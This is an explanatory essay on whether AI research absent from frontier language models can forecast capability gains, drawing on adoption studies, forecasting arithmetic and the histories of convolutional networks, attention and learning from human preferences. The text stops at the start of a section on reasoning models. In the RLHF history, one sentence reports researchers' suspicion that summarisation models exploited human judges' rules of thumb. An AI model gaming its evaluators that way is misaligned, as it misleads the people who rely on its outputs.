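# Can AI research that does not yet improve frontier language models signal future capability gains?

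## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier language model is one of the most capable general language models at a given date, and only a handful of companies build them. A far larger body of AI research surrounds these models. Researchers usually release it as preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, and they often test their ideas on small models or narrow tasks because that is what they can afford. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) counted at least 144 papers in every month of the first half of 2026 that proposed a way to train language models by reinforcement learning, which is one branch of the field. Most of this wider research has no visible effect on the frontier models of its day.

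People who forecast AI capabilities have to decide how much attention to give research that does not yet improve frontier language models. A common argument for giving it little is that the best models would already use it if it mattered. In 2025, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* made this argument about researchers who design alternatives to today's models. The commenter wrote that these researchers "are not stupid" and that if their work carried over to language in any straightforward way, "they would already have done that". Another commenter replied that many of the new designs could compete if somebody invested in them, but that it "just isn't worth the risk while the transformer gold-mine is still open". Both comments explain why a method might be missing from current models, but they lead to opposite forecasts about it.

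### How a language model is built, and where new ideas get in

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight or parameter. The network's architecture is the way its layers are arranged. Nearly all leading models use an architecture from 2017 called the Transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the Transformer's "attention" mechanism helps the network identify the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that determine a sentence's meaning.

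Developers of closed models publish little about how they build them, so an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, makes a better example. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes such a model, which its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, placed roughly three to six months behind the frontier. DeepSeek kept the Transformer but changed the connections between layers and added a new form of attention that compresses the model's record of earlier text. With a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of earlier text to draw on, the model needs 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor.

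Training then sets the weights. At each step the network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, a calculation traces how each weight contributed to the error, and a rule called the optimizer sets how far to move each weight. DeepSeek also changed the optimizer, using Muon for most of the network and keeping the older AdamW for a few parts. Its report credits Muon to papers from 2024 and 2025. For the next version, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company changed the optimizer again so that it treats each of the attention mechanism's parallel units separately.

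The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. For leading models, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. It accounts for much of a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train it. New ideas can change the training text as well as the network, for example through better filters, a different mix of sources or artificial data. The research group Epoch AI suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data.

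Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes it as a predictor and not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the result. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models this way for fields such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to imitate them all. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more computation for each answer. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and this extra computation.

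These entry points differ a good deal in how much time and computing they take. Developers can apply a new reinforcement learning method directly to an existing base model. Pan records that one such method, GSPO, appeared in a public training toolkit three days after its first preprint. A new architecture usually has to wait for the next pretraining run, where a wrong choice can waste months of computing.

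### What a leading indicator is

A leading indicator is an observable quantity or event that tends to change before the thing a forecaster wants to predict. Building permits are a standard example. In most of the United States, builders need a permit before breaking ground, so permits tend to rise before construction does. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* lists them among the ten components of an index that anticipates turning points in the business cycle by around seven months.

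The lead time is the interval between a signal and the event. It is short for building permits. The National Association of Home Builders' *Housing Starts and Building Permits* reports that nearly half of single-family homes start in the month of the permit and more than 90 percent within two months. NAHB's *Single-Family Home Construction Time Declines in 2025* (2026) reports an average wait of 1.4 months in 2025.

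The hit rate is the share of signals that the event follows. A permit for a house that nobody builds is a false positive. A late event also looks like a false positive until it happens, in research as in housing. The Census Bureau's *Data Relationships between Permits, Starts, and Completions* shows that in 2022 builders started 20.6 percent fewer apartments and other multifamily units than permits authorised. Only 12.4 points of that gap came from changes after the permit, including abandoned projects, redesigns and buildings that the Bureau reclassified as single-family houses. Another 4.5 points came from growth in the stock of units still waiting to start, and the rest came from revised figures. Events can also happen without a signal, since a few homes are built in places that require no permit.

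Here, the signal is a research result and the event is a gain in what frontier models can do. The hit rate is the base rate, the share of comparable results that eventually transfer. A result transfers when a method from one setting (a task, a model size, a type of system) proves useful in another. The comparison with housing makes research look more predictive than it is, because a permit is for a particular building at a known address. A preprint doesn't identify which model will use the result or in what year, and in most cases no model ever uses it.

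### Three claims that need separating

People who think neglected research matters may be making any of three claims. The existence claim is that some neglected work will turn out to matter. The narrower class claim is that some definable kind of neglected work predicts gains. The single-paper claim is that one particular result will lead to a gain.

The existence claim, that some of this research will later improve frontier models, is easy to support. Every component of today's flagships (a flagship is a developer's best public model) was once a proposal that no flagship used. Pan identified 1,598 preprints from January 2025 to June 2026 that each proposed a general method of reinforcement learning for language models. Even if each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering, independently of the others, the chance that at least one matters would be about 80 percent. That probability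 does not help predict whether any particular paper will matter.

The existence claim also does little to change a forecast. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts a version of it, saying that if current methods stopped improving with scale, the leading companies would try out the proposals "that they already have lying around". He still advises forecasters to extrapolate the present trend. His advice is consistent with the claim because the trend in past progress already includes the contributions of earlier neglected work.

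Establishing the class claim requires defining the class by features visible at publication, then showing that its members succeed more often than research in general. Pan's figures allow a rough attempt. Pan looked for 1,598 methods in seven open-source frameworks, the toolkits many practitioners use to train models, and found 37 of them, or 2.3 percent. Among papers from 2025, which had had more time to be adopted, the figure was 31 of 769, or 4 percent. Of the successful papers, 41 percent had trained models with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10 percent in a sample of the others. If those shares hold for all 769, about 13 of some 87 large-model papers succeeded, or 15 percent.

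A forecaster would find 15 percent much more useful than 4 percent. But Pan singled out model size after seeing that it showed one of the largest gaps, and features chosen that way tend to do worse on new cases. Inclusion in a framework is also not a capability gain, and Pan stresses that it does not even show that anyone uses the method. Moreover, a team that can train a model of 30 billion parameters is hardly on the margins of the field, and the methods that were included typically got in about a month after their preprints. So the neglected work that is easiest to identify as promising may also be the least neglected and offer almost no lead time.

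The single-paper claim would be the most useful because it specifies what will improve and perhaps when. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* came close to making one in 2025. The post drew on a line of work that included the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small network that solves puzzles, and predicted that a small model would have the language ability of GPT-4 within six months. A later scorecard, *2025 in AI predictions*, marks this prediction as false.

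One wrong prediction proves little, but there is more systematic evidence that such predictions are hard. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers gave 25 specialists in language processing 45 pairs of ideas and asked which idea in each pair would perform better on named benchmarks. Groups of five, who together spent more than 45 minutes on each prediction, chose correctly 48.9 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. The researchers had picked difficult pairs, so the result does not mean that experts have no judgement. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also describes such outcomes as very hard to predict, but notes that researchers form useful intuitions from earlier work. However, the 25 specialists had an easier task than a forecaster does, because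 they did not have to judge whether an idea would still work at a thousand times the scale or whether a company would adopt it.

### Three kinds of neglected work, and what success means for each

Some neglected work consists of components for language models, such as an optimizer, a variant of attention, or a new term in the reinforcement learning objective. A component succeeds if it is adopted, meaning that developers use it to train or run a frontier or near-frontier model, and there is evidence that it helped. The benefit is usually measured as compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to match the performance of a baseline (the existing method). This factor can change with scale. Adoption can be traced through technical reports. Pan read those of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found that 6 reported using at least one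 of 13 methods that several frameworks include. Developers can reach different conclusions about the same method. All seven frameworks include clip-higher, and LongCat-Flash-Thinking's developers used it, but MiniMax-M1's developers tried it and dropped it.

Other work comes from a different task, such as game playing, image generation or puzzles. It succeeds if the method transfers, meaning that it improves language models over a strong baseline while remaining recognisably the same method. The last condition matters because language models can build on older work that gave no sign of them. DeepSeek-V4 keeps its rewired layers stable with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, a decades-old procedure for balancing the rows and columns of a matrix, but nobody could reasonably have predicted a language model from that algorithm. Methods that failed to transfer are also easy to find. One of the LessWrong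 commenters recalled the excitement over Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, an alternative design for a network's layers, which people readily built into Transformers but which "just didn't improve anything".

The most ambitious work aims to replace the current paradigm, meaning the family of systems that share a basic learning method, or at least the architecture at its core. Some candidates could do roughly what Transformers already do, but at lower cost. Others, such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, might have abilities that language models lack. Either kind would have to match or beat the best language models across a broad range of tasks, including those that language models already do well, so a record score on one puzzle set is not enough.

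Forecasters have written down tests of this sort. The AI researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a bet, reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The forecasting site Metaculus opened a nearly identical question in May 2024, on which 19 forecasters put the chance of yes at 98 percent. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* uses a different test, under which a substantial fusion of a Transformer with other components counts if the result is much better than earlier models in some important respect.

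Whether a piece of research counts as a success can depend on the test. Researchers developed Mamba in 2023 as an alternative to the Transformer that needs less computation. It keeps a running summary of a text, whereas a Transformer looks back over all of it. Mamba has so far not replaced the Transformer, but VentureBeat reports that it has become part of hybrid models such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Such a hybrid could count as "Transformer-like" in the wager and as a new architecture under the looser Manifold rules, so a forecaster who picks the test after seeing the outcome can score Mamba as a failure or a success.

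## What absence from current flagship models shows

The argument that the best models would already use a method if it mattered depends on three premises: that outsiders can tell which methods flagship models use, that developers adopt useful methods quickly, and that developers have tried and rejected the methods still missing. If outsiders could see everything and adoption were always quick, a method's absence would nearly prove that it doesn't matter. When adoption is slow, what absence shows depends largely on whether developers have tested the method.

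### Whether outsiders can see what flagships use

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall may come from stricter indicators and a changed list of companies. Four of the indicators concern the model itself, including its size, components and architecture. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

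Published research reveals less than it used to about the methods in flagship models. Fortune (2026), citing an April 2025 Financial Times report, notes that Google DeepMind has introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. By the time an embargoed paper appears, the company has had at least half a year to put the method into a model.

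Open-weight models give a partial view of which methods developers use. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) compiled the attention designs of 59 model releases from 14 families, marking a design as undisclosed when its developer had not described it well enough. They found that the designs have become more varied and that more models now combine several kinds of attention. A method missing from one developer's models may be in regular use in another's.

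Outsiders can also learn much more about a model's architecture than about its training data. Anyone can inspect the architecture of a model they have downloaded, but the weights don't show how its developer chose or filtered the training text. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, yet Stanford CRFM scored them only 32 and 26 out of 100 for transparency.

Even specialists can be wrong about what their competitors use. MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, experimented with sliding-window attention for its M2 model. In full attention, every token can draw on every earlier token, so the compute needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. A sliding window reduces this compute by limiting some layers to the most recent tokens. MiniMax decided against it, and then OpenAI released GPT-OSS, an open-weight model that used it. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, recalls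 in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the MiniMax team was "pretty surprised to see its structure". A forecaster outside the industry is unlikely to guess better than that team what other developers use.

### Why a useful method can go unused

Adoption can be slow because trying a method at scale is expensive and the existing approach still works, as the "gold-mine" comment under *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* argued. The other side answered that no rival architecture had yet beaten even the 2019 345-million-parameter GPT-2 "weight for weight, at similar tasks", or matched it with far less training data. Both could be right, since a design may lack results because nobody has funded a large-scale test, and that lack of results may discourage funding. Its absence from flagship models can't settle the argument because both sides would expect it.

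Developers have invested in some alternatives. Besides the Mamba hybrids, *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) points to Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, which replaced some of their attention layers with more efficient mechanisms. Replacing part of a Transformer is less risky than replacing all of it, and it doesn't always require a new pretraining run. Tan and colleagues describe several ways to convert an existing model. One of them, LightTransfer, finds the layers that depend least on distant text and gives them a more efficient, local form of attention. The cost of switching is therefore a good explanation for the absence of a wholly new architecture, but it doesn't explain well why flagship models lack a component that developers could add to a model they already have.

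A paper can also leave out much of the engineering that a commercial service needs. Linear attention, which condenses earlier text into a fixed-size summary, should in theory need less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens. Sun explains that it still wasn't an easy choice for MiniMax, because it is more sensitive to the low-precision arithmetic that developers use to save memory and has to work with the usual techniques for reusing computation from earlier in a conversation and for drafting several tokens ahead. Sun thought all of these problems were solvable, but developers have to solve them before a commercial service can benefit from the method.

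Other methods work only when combined with another technique. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares full attention with a mixture of full and sliding-window layers, using a window of only 128 tokens. The mixture did noticeably worse on general benchmarks until the developers added an attention sink bias, a learned adjustment that lets the mechanism give little weight to all the tokens in view. With the bias, the mixture matched or beat full attention on those benchmarks and did better on hard reasoning tests. A team that tried the short window without the bias would have dropped a method that works. Results can also depend on the training data. Sun warns that an experiment on last month's mix of data might give the opposite result today.

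Hardware is the obstacle that a method's inventors can do least about. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced its title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware and software can also hold back good ideas, as they did deep neural networks for decades. Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts make up a whole. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the graphics chips and other accelerators that researchers use to train large networks, because manufacturers have optimised those chips for multiplying matrices.

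According to Hooker, a new chip typically took two to three years to develop and cost 30 to 80 million dollars, which made economic sense only if the chip would be used for more than three years. A method that needs different hardware therefore has to look like a safe commercial bet before anyone builds the hardware that could show how well it works. Chipmakers do sometimes add support for such methods later. In 2020 Hooker named two ways of compressing neural networks that existing hardware could not exploit, and expected the next few generations of chips to support them because the industry already agreed that they were useful. Support may take much longer for methods without that agreement.

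The hardware lottery can explain why a good method failed, but people can also use it to excuse a bad one. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware, and capsule networks may just not be very good. We have more evidence about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token after another. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) cites it as an approach that the field might neglect because current chips favour Transformers. At the end of 2025, the largest text diffusion model was LLaDA 2.0, with 100 billion parameters. Raschka puts it level with Qwen3 30B, a conventional language model less than a third of its size. Diffusion evidently works at that scale on existing chips, but the comparison doesn't suggest that hardware has held back a superior method.

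Researchers can also redesign a method to suit existing chips. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a model consult only the most relevant parts of a long text. It selects blocks of 128 tokens because chips handle regular blocks better than scattered tokens. With a million tokens of text, the method cut the attention computation per token by a factor of 28. Even with chip code written for the purpose, the measured speed-up was 14-fold for reading the text and 7.6-fold for generating more of it. A forecaster who took the abstract's 28-fold figure as the practical speed-up would have overestimated it by a factor of two or more.

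### Whether developers have looked

Few outsiders know what the leading companies have tested. Under the efficient-search objection, they don't need to know, because a method as valuable as its enthusiasts believe should not go unused for long when the rewards are large and many capable people are looking. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a method that cut that by 1 percent would save about half a billion dollars that year.

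OpenAI can also afford to look for useful ideas outside the company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The estimate doesn't show how much was spent on testing outside ideas, but a lack of computing is a poor explanation if OpenAI hasn't tried one that is cheap to test.

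The objection is even stronger for a method's inventors, who know it best and would get far more attention for a good result in language than for a record on a set of puzzles. The commenter on *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* who made this point thought the inventors would already have applied their work to language. If they could see a way to GPT-4's abilities within six months, the commenter added, they probably wouldn't have published at all. The post favoured a puzzle-solving network that nobody had shown generating text or images. Another commenter considered this very weak evidence that the design was unsuited to those tasks, but much stronger evidence that its inventors had not been able to make it work on them.

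This objection is stronger when a method takes little compute to test. An academic group often has enough compute to try a new reinforcement learning method on a small language model, so if a paper on such a method includes no language results, a forecaster should wonder why. But the same group can't pretrain a competitive model to demonstrate a new architecture. Companies can't try everything either. A developer would have had to run about 89 trials a month for a year and a half to test every reinforcement learning method in Pan's count.

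There is direct evidence that developers test outside ideas. Raschka lists a dozen refinements to GRPO, the reinforcement learning method DeepSeek popularized, and notes that both companies and academic researchers developed such improvements before developers used them to train leading models. Developers occasionally publish their failures too. In its R1 report, which Raschka quotes, DeepSeek described an unsuccessful attempt to use process reward models, which score the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. DeepSeek found that these reward models offered limited advantages given the extra computation they required.

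*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes in unusual detail how MiniMax tested and rejected sliding-window attention, which it credits to a 2020 paper. The company's engineers continued pretraining with various mixtures of window and full attention for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a mixture scored 85.6 and full attention 85.5, but on one test with 128,000 tokens of text, the mixture scored 72 and full attention 90. After fine-tuning, the mixture did better on some shorter tasks but solved only 50.2 percent of software problems, compared with 54.7 percent for full attention.

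MiniMax had already learned from an earlier model to distrust small tests. That model, which mixed linear and full attention, appeared to match full attention on the standard benchmarks of its day, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning.

MiniMax tested sliding windows more thoroughly than most academic groups could have, but its result did not settle whether they work, and Xiaomi reached the opposite conclusion. The two may have disagreed partly because MiniMax added the windows to a model it had already trained with full attention. Sun reports that many of a model's long-range attention patterns form early in pretraining and that further training could hardly change them. Such a test can show that a method is hard to add later without showing that it would fail in a model trained with it from the start.

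MiniMax also treated its own verdict as provisional. Sun wrote in October 2025 that the company was "always working on" more efficient attention. Eight months later, in June 2026, Lai and colleagues, including Sun, had a sparse design that performed on a par with full attention in a 109-billion-parameter model, and MiniMax used it in its next model, M3. The 2025 decision therefore did not end efficient attention at MiniMax, although the new design differs from a sliding window because it learns which blocks of text to consult instead of always taking the latest ones.

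One company's rejection of a method can influence others. Scholak (2025), who was working on models that mix full attention with more efficient kinds, responded to MiniMax's decision in *Trouble in LA LA Land*, writing that when a major lab reports such a failure, "your first instinct is to listen". If other teams abandon a method because MiniMax did, its absence from their models is not further evidence against it.

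### How much non-adoption should change an estimate

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to decide how much weight to give a method's absence from flagship models. Suppose the forecaster gives a new method a 5 percent chance of being useful to frontier models. Assume also that developers never adopt a useless method, and that they have a 20 percent chance of adopting a useful one within one year and a 70 percent chance within five. These numbers are illustrative, and the example initially assumes that outsiders can see every adoption.

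Out of 1,000 such methods, 50 are useful. After one year developers have adopted 10 of them, which leaves 40 useful methods among the 990 that nobody has adopted, or 4.0 percent. After five years they have adopted 35, which leaves 15 among 965, or 1.6 percent. In general, if *p* is the initial probability and *a* is the share of useful methods that developers have adopted so far, the probability that an unadopted method is useful is

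*p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *pa*).

A year of absence from flagship models lowers the estimate by only one percentage point from the initial 5 percent, which reflects how rare useful methods are. At that stage, a sceptic's doubts should rest almost entirely on that rarity and very little on the method's absence. Five years of absence lowers the initial estimate by more than two-thirds.

The result depends heavily on how fast developers adopt useful methods:

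| Assumed speed | Useful methods adopted within 1 year | Useful methods adopted within 5 years | Chance an unadopted method is useful after 1 year | Chance after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 95% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Medium | 20% | 70% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Slow | 5% | 30% | 4.8% | 3.6% |

With fast adoption, one year of absence from flagship models is as informative as five years with medium adoption. With slow adoption, even five years of absence leaves most of the original probability in place. Much of the LessWrong disagreement is about which adoption speed to assume. People who think the search for better methods is efficient will assume fast adoption, while those who think nobody will invest in alternatives while Transformers are profitable will assume slow adoption.

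Each can be right about different methods. The fast row suits reinforcement learning methods like the quick successes in Pan's study. A new architecture fits the medium row better, and a method that needs new chips belongs in the slow row or below it. Records of past adoptions also make adoption look faster than it is, because they leave out methods that will eventually be adopted but haven't been yet.

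The possibility that developers secretly use a method is a reason to think better of it when it appears neglected, but gives forecasters no extra reason to expect progress from it. Suppose that adoption is at medium speed but outsiders learn of only half the adoptions. Out of 2,000 methods, 100 are useful, and after five years developers have adopted 70 of these, 35 of them in secret. Outsiders see 1,965 methods that appear unused. Of these, 65 are useful, or 3.3 percent, about twice the figure without secrecy. But 35 of the 65 are already in flagship models and contribute to their current performance. Only the other 30, or 1.5 percent of the 1,965, could still produce a new gain, which is almost the same share as without secrecy.

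A published rejection can be stronger evidence against a method than a year without public news of it. Suppose that a serious test rejects 90 percent of useless methods but also 40 percent of useful ones, for reasons such as a missing companion idea or an unsuitable mix of data. One rejection then lowers the estimated probability that a method is useful from 5 percent to 2.3 percent, and a second, independent rejection lowers it to 1.0 percent. If the second developer dropped the method only because the first one had, the estimate should stay at 2.3 percent.

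## Methods from other fields that later drove language models

The adoption speeds in those examples were invented. Real ones vary widely. Of five methods that first worked on images, games, simulated robots or a narrow language task, the fastest took about four years to shape general language models and the slowest took more than thirty. Because all five succeeded, a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often such methods succeed. But their histories show what had to change before each method was adopted, and what an attentive reader could have noticed in the meantime.

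A later method descends directly from an earlier one if its developers adapted the earlier technique, which their equations and citations usually show. If they used a similar idea but not the technique itself, the later method merely resembles the earlier one. Only direct descent counts as transfer, because nearly every successful method resembles something older.

### Neural networks for vision

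Backpropagation, the error-tracing step in training a language model, works backwards from the last layer, using each layer's result to compute the result for the layer before it. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues popularised the method in 1986, but Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes that they were not the first to discover the basic idea.

Three years later, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, applied backpropagation to digits from zip codes on US mail. Their network was convolutional. Each unit in its early layers looked at only a 5-by-5-pixel patch of the image, and the units in a group all used the same weights, so each group in effect scanned the whole image for one feature. Because the weights were shared, the network had only 2,578 independent parameters for its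 98,442 connections. Training on 9,840 digits took about three days on a workstation, and the network misread 3.4 percent of the 2,707 test digits. Post office contractors had already located and separated the digits, but the network worked from the pixels rather than from features a programmer had designed.

Neural networks nevertheless remained a minority interest in computer vision for two more decades. Most vision researchers believed they had to design vision systems by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. A leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton describe this resistance in the prologue they added in 2017 to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, their paper on the network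 that ended it.

That network, AlexNet, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The winning entry failed to put the right category among its top five guesses for 15.3 percent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Part of the margin came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent. AlexNet was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, like the 1989 network, but it had about 23,000 times as many parameters (60 million) and learned from about 120 times as many examples (1.2 million photographs). Training took five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games.

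The researchers had also improved the method. They replaced the smooth function that units traditionally applied to their input with a simpler one, max(0, *x*), and in one test a network with the new function reached the same training error six times faster. They also used dropout, a recent technique that randomly switches off half the units in a layer during training so that the network can't rely on particular combinations of them. However, they said that neural networks had been held back since the 1980s by having far too little labelled data and computation. They called ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built, the "essential missing ingredient".

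AlexNet came 23 years after the zip-code network. For most of that time, sceptics could reasonably say that neural networks worked only on small problems, but the evidence against this view grew shortly before the contest. By 2012, the best error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits was below 0.3 percent, close to human performance. Dan Cireşan and his colleagues had also been winning smaller image-recognition contests since 2011 with convolutional networks that ran on GPUs.

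### Attention, from translation to GPT

Attention also solved a specific problem, but it needed much less time. In 2014, neural translation systems used one network to read a sentence and condense it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network to write the translation from that list. Both were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed length was a bottleneck, because a 50-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one.

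They kept a separate representation *hⱼ* for each position *j* in the source sentence. Before writing the *i*-th word of the translation, the model gives every position a score *eᵢⱼ* for its relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the representations:

*αᵢⱼ* = exp(*eᵢⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*eᵢₖ*)

*cᵢ* = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼ hⱼ*

The model then uses the average *cᵢ* to choose the word. A small network calculates the scores, and backpropagation trains it along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to label which English word corresponds to which French one.

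On English-to-French translation, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. Longer training raised it to 28.5, still below the 33.3 of Moses, a conventional system built on phrase tables. The new model beat Moses, by 36.2 to 35.6, only on sentences whose words were all in its 30,000-word vocabulary. A forecaster looking for the best translation system would therefore have had little reason to pick it. The better evidence was that the older neural design got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the one with attention showed no deterioration even at 50 words or more, as one would expect if the older design's fixed-length encoding had been the bottleneck.

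The model remained recurrent, however. Each step in reading a sentence needed the result of the step before, so GPUs, which are fast because they do many calculations at once, could not work on all the words of a training sentence together. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In their Transformer, every token produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens and uses the resulting weights to average their values:

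Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QKᵀ* / √*dₖ*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* collect the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, *dₖ* is the length of a key, and softmax converts scores into weights, as in the 2014 model. The Transformer computes the scores by multiplying queries by keys, which GPUs do very quickly, whereas the 2014 model used a small network. The Transformer also took parts from image recognition. It uses dropout, as AlexNet did, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and had made very deep vision networks easier to train.

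After three and a half days of training on eight GPUs, the larger Transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points above the previous best. On English-to-French it scored 41.8, compared with 41.3 for the previous best, a group of networks that took about 50 times as much compute to train. Vaswani and colleagues also showed that the design could learn to parse English sentences, the first hint that it could be useful beyond translation.

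OpenAI moved to a general language model a year later. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* describes how Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the first GPT, a 12-layer Transformer, to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it on individual tasks with few changes to its design. It beat the best previous results on 9 of 12 tasks, many of them from systems designed for a single task. The gain was 8.9 percentage points on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story. GPT did worse than a recurrent model on one of the smaller datasets, which had only 2,490 examples.

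Each step built directly on the one before. Vaswani and colleagues cite the 2014 paper for their basic mechanism, and Radford and colleagues say they chose the Transformer because it had done well at translation, document generation and parsing. Others had already pretrained and fine-tuned language models, but with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that could use only a short stretch of earlier text. The whole process took a little under four years. It was faster than in vision partly because the GPUs and the text already existed, and researchers still needed a design that could make full use of them.

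### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the system learn the reward from people. An agent plays a game or controls a simulated robot, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the behaviour that people prefer. If *R₁* and *R₂* are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, the method assumes that

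P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(*R₁*) / (exp(*R₁*) + exp(*R₂*))

and adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn the predicted reward. All of this runs at the same time, so people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour.

The researchers tried the method on Atari video games and simulated robots. For the robot tasks, the agents learned from about 700 comparisons. Contractors took three to five seconds for each comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours for a whole task. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it is hard to see how anyone would write a reward formula. Christiano and colleagues credit the basic approach to work by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, which dealt with much simpler tasks, and describe their own main contribution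 as scaling it up to deep neural networks.

Language models in 2017 could not yet write text worth comparing. GPT changed that, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) combined the two lines of research. The OpenAI team included three people who had co-written the 2017 paper and Alec Radford, first author on the GPT paper. They got good results with only 5,000 human comparisons when they trained a model to continue text in a particular style. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, their models copied whole sentences from the original text. Human judges liked the summaries very much, but the researchers suspected that the models were exploiting the judges' simple rules of thumb.

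A second OpenAI study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), focused on summaries of Reddit posts and gave the method the form that became standard. People compare several summaries of the same post, a reward model learns from their choices, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO trains the language model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. Researchers can then repeat the cycle with summaries from the improved model.

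The last step was to extend the method beyond a single task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI created InstructGPT by applying the same method to GPT-3 with a broad range of written instructions. OpenAI kept the architecture and added only the training on human data. People rated the resulting answers as more appropriate and found that the models followed explicit constraints more reliably. According to Raschka, this kind of training produced the original ChatGPT later that year.

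The InstructGPT paper appeared a little under five years after the Atari paper and ten years after the 2012 work that the Atari paper built on. The method's history is unusually easy to trace because largely the same people carried it from one setting to the next, and the InstructGPT paper cites both the 2017 and 2020 studies as the source of its technique.

### Games, search and reasoning models

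Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, look like another example, with game-playing programs as their predecessors, but the connection is less direct.

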